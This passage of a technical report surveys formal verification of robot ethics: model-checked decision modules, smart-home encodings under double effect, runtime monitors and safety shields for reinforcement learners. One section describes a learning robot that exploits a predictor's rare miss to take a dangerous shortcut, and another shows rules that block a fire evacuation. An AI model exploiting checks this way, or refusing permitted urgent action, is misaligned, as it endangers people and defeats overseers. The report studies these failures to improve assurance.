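If the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to human 1, it will never believe that human 1 has fallen into the hole. The same holds for human 2. Both properties can be proved because, in this grid, the hole blocked the way to human 2 whenever both humans were in danger. The safe-path condition therefore excluded the case in which the robot could reach either human but would have to abandon the other.

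The original experiments used small, simple robots called e-pucks, with others in the role of humans. With one "human", the robot diverted it from the hole every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the grid, the robot always saves at least one and saves both about 28% of the time.

The figures are not comparable. In the grid, the robot can reach any square in one step, while an e-puck often did not have time to reach both of the other e-pucks. The humans in the grid move at random, while the e-pucks headed steadily for the hole, and the result depended on noise and on small differences in each one's starting time and direction. The e-puck program also scored its actions with a weighted sum instead of filtering them. A success rate depends on the robot and its surroundings, and the isolated proof contains no information about either.

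### A robot checked against Asimov's laws

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), took a practical lesson from the grid: it is hard to extract an accurate model of ethical reasoning from Python code that is tightly embedded in a larger program. They built a new ethical layer for a humanoid NAO robot and kept the reasoning separate. The layer sits between the software that proposes tasks, such as walking to an object, and the software that turns a task into movements. It has four modules:

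- A simulation module predicts where each task would leave the robot and the human.
- An ethical decision module compares the predictions and selects a task.
- A planner module proposes more tasks if all the original ones would leave the human too close to danger.
- An "ethical black box" records the data and the reasoning behind each decision.

The team used Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics as a test code of ethics. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The team chose these laws because they are familiar and simple, but does not recommend them for real robots.

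The decision module first compares two tasks by how close the human would come to danger. If the tasks tie, it compares how close the robot would get to the place a human has sent it, and then how close the robot would come to danger. Walking distance or waiting time settles any remaining tie. Tasks tie on a measure if both fall on the right side of a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, a task that leaves the human 1.6 metres from danger ties with one that leaves the human three metres away.

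A second NAO played the human in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres that contained a dangerous object and a safe one. The ethical robot avoided the dangerous object when it only had a goal there, but walked to it when the human ordered it to. When the human headed for the dangerous object, the robot moved into its path, and the human's collision avoidance stopped it within half a metre of the robot. The robot intercepted the human even when it had been ordered to go elsewhere, and carried out the order afterwards. The simulated travel times were inaccurate, so the robot approached from the side rather than the front, but it revised its plan about once a second and still arrived in time. Bremner and colleagues describe one trial for each of five settings, as representative of several, so there is no success rate to compare with the e-puck figures.

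For the proof, a translator converted the decision module into a form that AJPF could run, and a stand-in environment supplied the results of all comparisons between tasks. Write t₁ ≺h t₂ if task t₁ is better for the human's safety, t₁ ≺o t₂ if it is better for obedience, and t₁ ≺r t₂ if it is better for the robot's own safety. With P for "the program has calculated that", the three laws become:

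- □(B current(t₁) → ¬P(t₂ ≺h t₁))
- □(B current(t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺o t₁) → P(t₁ ≺h t₂))
- □(B current(t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺r t₁) → P(t₁ ≺h t₂) ∨ P(t₁ ≺o t₂))

The second formula, for instance, allows the robot to choose the less obedient task only if that task is safer for the human. These formulas follow the paper's explanation, but its printed versions of the first and third do not. As printed, the first would forbid t₁ whenever t₁ is safer for the human, and the third swaps the human's danger and the robot's.

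With two tasks, AJPF explored 1,192 states and checked each formula in under a minute. With three tasks, the team stopped the search after a week. The search grows this quickly because each pair of tasks has three possible results on each of the three laws and two on the final tie-breaker, which makes 54 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, so there are 54³ = 157,464 combinations, and the program has to work through many steps for each.

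The unrestricted environment also caused a false alarm. When the team tried to prove that the module eventually selects some task, AJPF quickly returned a counterexample. The environment had supplied circular comparisons, in which t₁ beats t₂, t₂ beats t₃ and t₃ beats t₁, so no task beat all the others and the module selected none. Real distances cannot form such a circle, so the team restricted the environment to comparisons without circles and supported this assumption with informal proofs. AJPF then verified the properties for three tasks, exploring about 1.7 million states in 64 to 76 hours for each of the three laws.

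The module in the rescue trials compared five tasks: the two original tasks and three added by the planner. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient for the verification because the planner adds three, but that seems too strong. The gap is probably harmless. The module selects a task only if it beats each of the others in a direct comparison, so the verified properties should hold for any number of tasks, although AJPF did not check this separate argument.

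A larger gap is that the proof takes the comparisons as given. AJPF did not check the code that predicts distances and applies thresholds, although the thresholds help determine when the robot may break a law. In the last trial, the team lowered the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre and turned on a rule that favours longer waiting times. The robot then intercepted the human much closer to the dangerous object. The proof cannot show whether 1 metre is enough.

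### Five conditions for a guarantee about conduct

A proof about the component supports a guarantee about the whole system's behavior only if five further conditions hold. The papers discuss most of these separately, but the arrangement and names are this report's own.

| Condition | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Mediation | Every consequential action passes through the ethical component |
| Faithful annotation | The outcomes reported to the component are the ones the option would have |
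| Vocabulary coverage | The ethical policy names every harm that matters |
| Option coverage | If an acceptable option exists, it is among those offered to the component |
| Integrity | The component now running is the one that engineers verified |

Suppose that at least one option is acceptable, meaning that it causes no harm that matters. Option coverage ensures that the component receives such an option, and faithful annotation ensures that its label lists no violations. Integrity ensures that the proof applies to the running component, so the component selects an option with a clean label, though perhaps a different one. Faithful annotation then implies that the selected option causes none of the named harms, and vocabulary coverage implies that no other harms matter. Mediation ensures that the system carries out this option and does nothing else of consequence. If any one of these conditions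 does not hold, the argument fails at the step that relies on it.

When every option does some harm, the argument also requires that the least harmful option be among those offered and that the annotations contain enough detail to rank it correctly.

It was simple to make every action pass through the engine in the 2015 grid, because the engine sat inside the only function that could select an action. In the NAO robot, tasks pass through the ethical layer, but the movements that carry them out do not. Ethan's ordinary plans bypass the ethical comparison because they are assumed to be ethical by default. Arkin's governor for military systems, as Dennis and Fisher describe it, examined a command only if it involved lethal force. Its guarantee therefore depends on lethal commands being recognised before the governor examines them.

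Faithful annotation failed on the robot's first move in the grid, to the far corner. The engine labelled the move harmless because it looked only one action ahead, but the move left the robot unable to help human 2. The NAO robot's predictions rest on assumptions about people: they walk in a straight line towards an object, do not know which objects are dangerous, and are safe if they stand still. These assumptions suited the second robot, whose program the team controlled, but a person may turn round or stand still in a dangerous place. Arkin's team stated that its work assumed accurate identification of targets "despite the fog of war", and in its case studies it supplied the necessary information in advance.

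In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed an architecture that moves this problem into separate modules. An "ethical arbiter" compares the options using annotations from several "evidential reasoners", one for each kind of ethical concern. Verifiers can then check the arbiter's logic separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Checking the evidence will require different methods for different concerns. A simulator can predict collisions, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can show whether a robot threatens a person's free will, or whether it breaches privacy when information passes between families and health workers. If a module learns from data to make its predictions, its errors may also change over time.

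Checking the component in isolation cannot establish that its vocabulary covers the relevant harms, because the stand-in environment draws its outcomes from the same list as the component. The consequence engine used four outcomes, and AJPF tested every combination of them. If designers forget a harm, it is missing from the program, the environment and the formulas, and every proof still succeeds. Bremner and colleagues name free will, privacy and dignity among the values that robots may affect, but their robot measures only distances and waiting times. When it steps into someone's path, its annotations do not record that it has limited that person's freedom to walk on. Dennis and Fisher (2024) also stress that the check covered the program's order of preferences, not whether those preferences match the values of the people affected.

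The component chooses only among the options it is given, and a proof about the component does not cover how those options are generated. In the e-puck experiments, the controller proposed every square of a small area, which is impractical in most settings. The NAO robot's planner offers only three points on the human's predicted path: the earliest one the robot can reach in time and two further along. Bremner and colleagues say that this rule suits their scenario but does not generalise well and probably misses the best solutions. The planner never proposes shouting, for example, so the component cannot choose it even if a shout would stop the person.

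Integrity covers two gaps. The first is between the program and what the model checker examined. In 2015, AJPF verified a rewritten engine, but the e-pucks had run the original Python program with its weighted sums, so the proof did not cover them. The 2019 automatic translation only narrows this gap, because it accepts only a restricted form of Python, a language without an official formal definition. The team recommends a model checker that works on Python directly. The second gap appears if an update, an attacker or the system itself changes the component after the proof.

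### Monitoring the assumptions while the system runs

Engineers can check some of these conditions while the system is running. Runtime monitoring, also called runtime verification, compares the system's events with a formal description of what should happen. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) use it to test the assumptions behind a proof.

One published example is a cruise control agent with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. Each time the agent checks its inputs, a stand-in environment can return any of 16 combinations. Assuming that nobody presses both pedals at once leaves 12, which reduces the number of possible input sequences over ten rounds by a factor of almost 18. If the agent's program crashed when both pedals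 were down, the proof would still succeed because the verifier, AJPF, never tries that case, but the car would fail the first time a driver pressed both.

To guard against this, Ferrando and colleagues write the assumption once and use it twice. They express it as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events are allowed. One program turns the expression into the environment for AJPF, and another turns it into a monitor for the running car. The monitor starts with an expression τ₁. When it observes an event e, it looks for a permitted step

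τ₁ →ᵉ τ₂

and continues with τ₂, which describes what may happen from then on. If no step fits, the monitor raises an error, because the system has left the conditions under which the proof holds. It also raises an error if the system stops at a point where the expression requires more events.

During testing, an error shows that an assumption was wrong, and the developers can revise it, run the proof again and return to testing. After deployment, an error can trigger a handover to a person or a failsafe, or make the system reason again about its own safety. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added a simpler language for writing the assumptions and applied the method to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity as well as to the cruise control. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in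 intelligent logical agents* (2024) reports that in most cases the time a monitor needs to check a trace expression grows only in proportion to the number of events.

Monitoring also addresses a weakness of safety arguments completed before deployment. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* that separating evidence gathered during development from evidence gathered in operation produces fragmented arguments that cannot adapt when the system changes.

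A monitor can detect only problems that show up in the events it receives. In the cruise control, it receives the agent's actions and every belief that the sensor software adds or removes. It will detect beliefs that imply the driver is pressing both pedals, but it will miss a false report of "safe" when a lorry is blocking the lane, because "safe" is a permitted belief. To test faithful annotation, engineers would have to give the monitor the predicted outcomes and a separate measurement of what happened. A monitor that received the ethical component's selections could also test mediation by reporting any action that the component had not selected. But a harm that the designers forgot to name produces no event to observe, and neither does an option that the planner never generated.

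A monitor detects some violations too late. It raises its error after observing the forbidden event, and in the pedal example the agent may already have received the same input and crashed. It may take an injury to disprove a prediction that nobody will be hurt. Some assumptions cannot be disproved by any observation. If a proof assumes that the control tower will eventually answer, a monitor cannot report a violation even after an hour of silence, because the answer might still come. Engineers can replace "eventually" with a deadline, but then they have to prove their property again under the new assumption.

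Detecting an error late is good enough if the system can still correct itself. In the NAO experiment, decisions were a second apart and the robot that played the human moved only about two centimetres between them, so prediction errors did little damage. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres in a second. The response to an error also has to be safe. A slow robot can stop, but an unmanned aircraft that is low on fuel still needs a place to land.

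## Checking that the encoded rules are the right ones

The proofs described so far check a component against a policy that its designers wrote, so they would succeed even if the policy were bad. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher therefore divided the properties of ethical reasoning that a verifier might prove into two classes. Proving implementation properties shows that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always selects the least bad option according to that theory. Proving scenario properties shows that people have encoded the right rules. For these, a verifier describes a situation, decides what the right action would be, and checks that the system takes it.

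Dennis and Fisher compare this division to the one between verification, which means checking whether engineers have built the system correctly, and validation, which means checking whether they have built the correct system. Their work on unmanned aircraft includes both. The check with anonymous plans tested the implementation, and the check that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available tested the ranking. Scenarios can also be very general. In her 2023 slides, Dennis lists "sanity checks", such as overriding safety concerns and legal constraints, alongside probing specific cases.

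### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher's main example is a program that controls a smart home. It runs on Juno, their team's version of the HERA software library, which Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017). HERA can evaluate the same action under several ethical principles. One is the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and never permits harm as a means to a good end.

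To use HERA, a designer writes a small causal model of the situation. The smart home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Its model contains five mechanisms:

- The lights are on if the agent turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or there is daylight.
- People leave the house if the agent attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.
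- There is danger in the house if there is a fire.

The designer also gives consequences a utility. Here the lights being on has utility −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe has utility +10. The printed example lists no other utilities, so the others are presumably zero. Finally, the designer states which consequences each action is intended to have. An action a is permissible under the principle of double effect if it meets all five of these conditions:

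| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Acceptable act | The action itself has u(a) ≥ 0 |
| No intended harm | Every intended consequence c has u(c) ≥ 0 |
| Intended good | At least one intended consequence c has u(c) > 0 |
| No harm as a means | No consequence with negative utility causes one with positive utility |
| Positive balance | The utilities of all the consequences that occur add up to more than zero |

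In this model, x causes y if both occur and y would not have occurred without x. To test this, the program sets x to false, leaves the other mechanisms in place and recalculates what follows.

Suppose a fire starts after dark. Turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation gets everyone out, with a total utility of −1 + 10 = +9. If the lights had been off, people could not have seen, so they would not have left and would not have been safe. This makes the lights a cause of their safety. Because the lights have negative utility, the program classifies them as a harm used as a means to a good end and forbids the evacuation.

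The other options fail too:

| Option | Result | Balance | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and evacuation | People see, leave and are safe | +9 | No harm as a means, no intended harm, intended good |
| Evacuation only | Nobody can see, so nobody leaves | 0 | Intended good, positive balance |
| Lights only | People can see but stay in danger | −1 | No intended harm, intended good, positive balance |
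| Neither | People stay in danger | 0 | Intended good, positive balance |

When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing by default. HERA must approve every other action, so doing nothing, the most harmful choice in a fire, is the only one that bypasses the ethical check. HERA's principle of double effect could not have assessed this choice properly. Lindner and colleagues note that the principle does not apply to refraining, because they model refraining as having no direct consequences.

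Dennis and Fisher attribute the fault to the rule against using harm as a means, but the printed model also breaks two other conditions. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of turning them on, so the agent intends something with negative utility. It also lists people leaving the house as the intended consequence of an evacuation attempt but gives leaving no utility, so the agent intends nothing positive. For this second reason, the model would forbid an evacuation even in daylight, when nobody needs the lights.

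This may be an accident of simplifying the example for print. Dennis showed a fuller version in talks as early as 2021. In that version, leaving the house has utility −1 and being able to see has utility 0 or 2, depending on the context. The balance is then +8 or +10. With these numbers alone, a daylight evacuation is also impermissible, because leaving the house is now a harm that the agent both intends and uses as a means to safety.

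The formula for the rule against harm as a means also differs between publications. The 2017 formula prohibits a negative consequence from causing a positive one, and Dennis and Fisher describe the rule the same way in words. But their printed formula is stricter and requires everything that a negative consequence causes to be negative too. The smart home fails under both versions, but in another model the two could give different results for a harm with only neutral effects. A verifier therefore needs to know which version the program implements.

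### The proposed repair

Dennis and Fisher now favour treating the use of electricity as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have utility 0, and the use of electricity would have −1. People would still have escaped if the lights had worked without electricity, so its use is a side effect of the evacuation and not a means to it. The balance is still +9. This change also removes the intended harm, though the printed model would still need to list people's safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation.

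The team that built Juno could not agree on a satisfactory solution, which is partly why they left the example out of their 2021 paper. Even in 2024, Dennis and Fisher wrote only that they were "moving to a belief" in this solution.

There is good reason to hesitate over the repair, because it changes the verdict without changing any fact about the house or how much anyone values electricity. A designer could use the same method to excuse real wrongs. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a care robot lies to an elderly man, Mr Smith, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie motivates him, and he becomes healthy. His false belief has utility −1 and his health has +5. HERA forbids the lie, as it forbids the evacuation, because something bad, in this case the false belief, causes the good result. If a designer moved the −1 to a later consequence, such as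 a loss of trust, HERA would permit the lie.

In a more troubling HERA example, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea. In the model, his death does not cause the rescue, because the boat would stay afloat even if he survived in the water. HERA therefore does not count his death as a means, and the principle of double effect permits the crew to throw him overboard. Many people would say that this uses him as a means. The verdict depends on how the designer separates an event from the harm it does, so anyone who approves the encoding has to approve its causal structure as well as its utilities.

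### Why approval can miss a fault

One advantage of explicit rules is that the people affected can read them. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue that the system still needs further verification after these stakeholders have confirmed that the rules and priorities match their values. Some supporters of explicit encodings argue instead that this confirmation makes the system correct by construction, so no further verification is needed.

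Every line of the smart-home model looks reasonable. Lights use electricity, people need to see to get out, and safety matters far more than the electricity bill. The fault comes from how several lines interact with the rule against harm as a means, so a reader who checks them one by one has no reason to object. Dennis and Fisher missed it because they had not fully understood the principle's conditions. They do not report that outside stakeholders reviewed the model, so the example shows that experts can overlook such a fault in their own encoding. Less specialised readers would probably miss it too.

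Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) provide broader evidence in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. They studied 233 social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules for systems such as care robots and drones that detect tree disease. Teams of stakeholders, including ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers, wrote the rules. Under a typical rule, a care robot must start dressing a patient within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open. Across nine case studies, the teams used a logical checker to find 62 issues, about one for every four rules. The issues included conflicts, redundant rules, and rule sets that permitted too much or too little.

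The smart home has a fault of the last kind. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) calls a rule set over-restrictive for a purpose if the system cannot achieve any of that purpose's goals while obeying the rules. The smart home's rules fit this definition if the purpose is to evacuate the house in a fire at night.

A scenario check can reveal such a fault because it tests what the system does. Residents can say that the house should evacuate in a fire without understanding double effect. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that it would, whatever the time of day or other background facts. With the rules in the example, this property fails for a fire after dark, and a model checker can find that case even if nobody thought to consider fire and darkness together.

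The scenarios must include actions that the system should take, because a system that does nothing passes every test for forbidden actions. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) describes such a test for rules on collecting people's financial data. A logical solver first confirmed that the rules were consistent, then that they excluded several violations, such as collecting data after someone had withdrawn consent. A further test confirmed that the rules allow data collection when all the ethical requirements are met. Only this last test would have failed if the rules had prohibited all data collection.

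Asking people to approve the rules is still useful because they can point out a harm that the designers forgot, which a model checker cannot do. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes interviews in which academic experts reviewed the rules for a care robot. The interviewers asked whether the rules were clear, complete, correct and in line with ethical values, and whether any were missing. The experts had all published research on this type of rule, so their approval is weak evidence that patients or nurses would understand and accept the rules.

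### When people disagree about the right answer

Scenario checks need a right answer, but ethical dilemmas often have no answer that everybody accepts. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher point out that people disagree about many such cases and that small changes in the description can change people's judgements. If nobody can say what the correct output is, a verifier seems to have nothing to check the system against.

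This objection does not affect implementation properties, because a verifier can prove that a component follows its ranking even if people dispute the ranking. Scenario properties need an agreed answer, but only for the situations they cover. For example, a requirement to evacuate in a fire does not specify what to do in any other situation.

A smart home can face both kinds of situation. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, describe a home shortly before Christmas in which a mother has not yet wrapped her presents. The home can turn on a video game, which is bad for the child but keeps the child quiet. The three principles they tested each recommend something different:

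- Utilitarianism recommends just turning on the game, because the mother will then watch her favourite television show, which has a higher utility than wrapping presents.
- Kantian ethics recommends turning on the game and reminding her about the presents, because the child will benefit from them.
- Double effect recommends doing nothing, because both other options use something bad for the child to achieve something good.

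Writing a scenario property that makes one of these answers correct would be arbitrary. But people who disagree about the video game can still agree that the house should evacuate in a fire.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, hold that ethicists agree on the right action in many particular cases, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They check the principles their system has learned with an "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes as a form of validation that compares the machine's choices with an ethicist's. Ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. The percentage alone does not show whether the other 17 answers were mistakes or cases on which ethicists also disagree with one another.

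Keeping machines out of disputed decisions is sensible when a person can take over, as when a care robot can call a nurse. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask people what they think is right. But if an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, there is no time to ask, and going straight on is also a choice, so designers have to pick a disputed answer in advance. Verifiers can then prove that the aircraft follows it, but the proof is not evidence that the answer is right.

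Comparing principles can help find disputed cases before deployment. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which utilitarianism and a "Pareto" principle disagreed in exactly the cases that people found morally difficult. The Pareto principle permits an option unless another is better in one respect and no worse in any other. But a disagreement between principles can also come from a mistake in the encoding. In the smart home, double effect forbids an evacuation that utilitarianism supports, although few people would find a house fire morally difficult. Designers can therefore use disagreements to choose which cases to examine, but they still have to work out whether each one comes from a moral difficulty or an encoding mistake.

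### Changing the rules with the context

Some rules are right at one time of day and wrong at another. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, introduced Juno in 2021 to handle such changes. A Juno agent has a default encoding and a set of context rules. Each context rule is a pair

(φ, f)

where φ is a guard, a logical formula that is true in that context, and f is an update that changes the encoding. In one of their examples, an agent decides whether to turn off a light that is on. A light being off is always worth +1, but the cost of poor visibility depends on the context:

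| Context | Cost of poor visibility | Effect on visibility | Utility of turning the light off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | −10 | None | +1 |
| Evening | −10 | Poor visibility | +1 − 10 = −9 |
| Night | 0 | Poor visibility | +1 + 0 = +1 |

The agent turns the light off by day and at night but leaves it on in the evening.

In each cycle, Juno updates its beliefs, returns to the default encoding, and applies the update of every context rule whose guard is true. HERA then determines which actions are permissible under the new encoding, and Juno selects and performs one. Juno allows several contexts to apply at once, such as night and fire, whereas Ethan treated an aircraft as being in exactly one context at a time.

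Two updates could set the same value differently, and the result would then depend on which one Juno applied last. Dennis and colleagues therefore require the context rules to be consistent. If two guards can be true together and both updates set the utility of a consequence c, they must set it to the same number:

u₁(c) = u₂(c)

The same requirement applies to whether an action or consequence is good or bad for a particular person. In the team's smart home example, leaving the house has a small negative value, which becomes 0 in a fire. If a user added a rule for snow that set this value to −5, the rules would be inconsistent, because a fire can happen while it is snowing. The team left other ways of handling conflicts between contexts to future work.

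Consistency does not make the combined rules right. To test them, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check the property

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

where D means that the agent has attempted the action. In words, it is always the case that if the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. AJPF let the contexts switch on and off in every possible combination and sequence. The property held for both agents that the team tested, one utilitarian and one Kantian.

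The Kantian agent follows the rule that nobody may serve merely as a means to someone else's end. In HERA, this forbids an action if a person is a means to its goal but does not benefit from any of its goals. The agent may therefore turn on the games console to keep noisy children quiet while a parent wraps the children's presents, but not while a parent watches television. The rule does not rank the actions it permits, so when the children are already quiet, the agent is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. The team therefore used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions, and the proof for the Kantian agent covers both the Kantian rule and the utilitarian choice.

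The property requires only that the agent eventually attempt an evacuation. In the smart home model described earlier, an attempt in the dark gets nobody out. "Eventually" also sets no deadline. A stronger scenario property would require people to be able to see when the evacuation begins and would limit how many cycles the agent may take to start it.

### After a user edits the rules

Dennis and colleagues expect users to change the encoding as their views change, for instance about how much time children should spend on games. Trial and error may be good enough for that, but not where safety is involved. After changing the rules, a user can instead rerun the model checker. If a property no longer holds, the counterexample shows a situation in which the change causes the violation.

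Suppose a resident is tired of the house waking people up. In one of the paper's examples, being safe has a utility of 50 and being awake at night has a utility of −1. The resident changes the −1 to −60. If an evacuation wakes everyone, a utilitarian agent now gives it a utility of 50 − 60 = −10 and prefers to do nothing. The new rules are still consistent because the fire rule does not set the utility of being awake. In a daytime fire drill, the agent would still evacuate the house. But AJPF would return a run in which night falls, a fire starts and the agent never evacuates it.

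The resident can see from the counterexample which combination of contexts causes the problem, but not how to fix it. They could reduce the penalty for being awake, add a rule that removes it during a fire, or decide that the property is too strict. They may not be allowed to make that last choice. Dennis and colleagues note that some legal and social requirements apply whatever the user prefers, so someone else may have to write those properties and prevent users from changing them. They also ask whose values the encoding captures, who is left out of the consultation, and when society's values should override an individual's. Their method can check a property once someone has chosen it, but it does not answer those questions. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' preferences could rerun standard scenarios after each change and report any conflict.

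The MCAPL Project's public code distribution includes both Juno and AJPF, so other verifiers can repeat the checks and add their own scenarios.

All these results assume that the agent recognises its context correctly. Juno receives facts from outside and treats any fact missing from its beliefs as false. If a smoke detector fails, the agent therefore uses its ordinary rules. The fire property still holds in that case, just as the taxiing rule still holds when an aircraft wrongly believes it has clearance. AJPF also did not test contexts that nobody had described. If no rule specifically covers gas leaks, Juno uses the default encoding and any other rules that apply, even if the sensors detect the gas.

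## When the parts around the component learn

In many autonomous systems, some of the software outside the ethical component learns. A camera system may recognise people with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts to fit examples. A robot may learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, or learn its ethical rules from people's corrections. The guarantee provided by a proof about the component depends on which part learns.

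### Learned predictions have error rates

If a neural network supplies the annotations and nothing else changes, the proof about the component's choice still holds. But the faithfulness of the annotations now depends on the network's error rate, because a trained network labels most options correctly but not all.

In the brake failure from the Ethan scenarios, a single error by the network can send the aircraft toward a person. The aircraft should turn left, because an airport worker is standing on the right. If the network misses the worker, the row of violations for turning right changes from 0101 to 0001. This ranks better than 0011 for turning left, so the aircraft turns toward the worker. It also turns right if the network reports a person on the left where there is nobody, because the row for turning left becomes 0111, which ranks worse than 0101. Ethan applies its ranking correctly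 both times. Because a false alarm can also cause the wrong turn, engineers cannot solve the problem just by making the network report a harm at the slightest suspicion.

If the network has a probability p of missing a harm in each decision, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

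| Chance of a miss per decision | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Not every miss leads to harm, because the component might have rejected that option anyway. But demonstrating a low error rate takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a miss, and for 0.001% they need about 300,000. The trials also have to resemble the decisions the system will face in use.

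### When a learner finds the predictor's mistakes

Misses are rarely independent. A network normally produces the same output for the same input, so it will miss the same harm again in the same circumstances. Dependence alone need not make the system more dangerous. If those circumstances are rare, the misses cluster, and a long run without any is more likely than it would be if they were independent. Even with dependent misses, the chance of at least one in n decisions is at most n × p, where p is the chance of a miss in each decision.

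That limit holds only if p is the error rate for the options the system chooses, and a learner can change this rate. Suppose a delivery robot earns more reward for faster deliveries, and each of 1,000 shortcuts would take it dangerously close to people. The predictor recognises the danger in 999 of them and misses it in one. A robot that picked shortcuts at random would get past the filter once in 1,000 attempts on average. A robot that learns from reward will try many shortcuts, earn nothing extra from the blocked ones, and end up taking the unblocked one on almost every delivery, without any intention to deceive. The predictor then errs on almost every delivery, even though it misjudges only 0.1% of the shortcuts.

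*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a similar problem in a warehouse example. A delivery agent trains mostly in the main corridor, then identifies a rarely visited shortcut as a good choice. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data contained no examples of the forklift traffic there. By pursuing reward, the agent ends up in a place where its predictions are poor.

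Engineers should therefore measure the predictor's errors on the options that the trained system prefers, and repeat the measurement as those preferences change. An error rate from a random sample can be accurate for the options as a whole but far lower than the rate for the options the system prefers.

### Computing a shield

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It learns an action policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each state. This is different from the ethical policy, which ranks concerns. One way to make such a learner safe is to put a fixed filter between it and the outside world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a filter, called a shield, from a formal specification.

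One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, although nobody has told it how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The computation has five steps:

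1. Write the requirements in temporal logic and translate them into an automaton that enters an error state when the system breaks one. This works only for safety requirements, whose violation always shows after a finite number of steps.
2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, that describes the environment coarsely but allows everything the real environment might do. Here it records how fast the water can rise and fall.
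3. Combine the two automata into a game between the environment, which chooses the next observation, and the controller, which chooses the next action. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Find the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which some observation leaves the controller with no action that stays in the set. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to remove.
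5. Permit only the actions that keep the game in W.

If g is the current state of the game, l is the observation and δ gives the next state, the shield permits

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

The tank's shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second can bring the level to 99, but from 94 the same inflow could bring it to 100. The shield also keeps an open valve from closing below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could then empty the tank. Neither threshold appears in the specification. A filter that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 97 litres, and a second later nothing could rule out an overflow.

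The guarantee holds however the learner chooses among the permitted actions, even if it has just started, has learned badly or never stops changing. The game starts in W, every observation leaves at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads back into W. The system therefore never leaves W, which contains no error state. The delivery robot's trick would fail against a sound shield, because the shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation.

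The shield's safety guarantee then holds only while the environment stays within the abstraction. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, the shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank can reach 102. The construction counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the controller, because no controller can be expected to handle an environment its designers ruled out. So once the shield detects a departure, it permits every action. Engineers can use the detection as an alarm, as with the monitors described earlier, but they have to add a safe response themselves.

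Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulations of grid worlds, a car, the water tank and the submarine game Seaquest. Computing the shields for the first three took two seconds or less. The car never crashed with its shield, whereas the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners also learned faster in most of the experiments because they wasted less time on failures. But these were small worlds, and the team had an exact model of the grids. Nine years later, Delgrange still objects that such methods either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety or do not scale to large domains.

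A shield also cannot resolve an ethical dilemma. If every action in the system's starting state might break a requirement, that state lies outside W and no shield exists.

### A supervisor for learned behaviour

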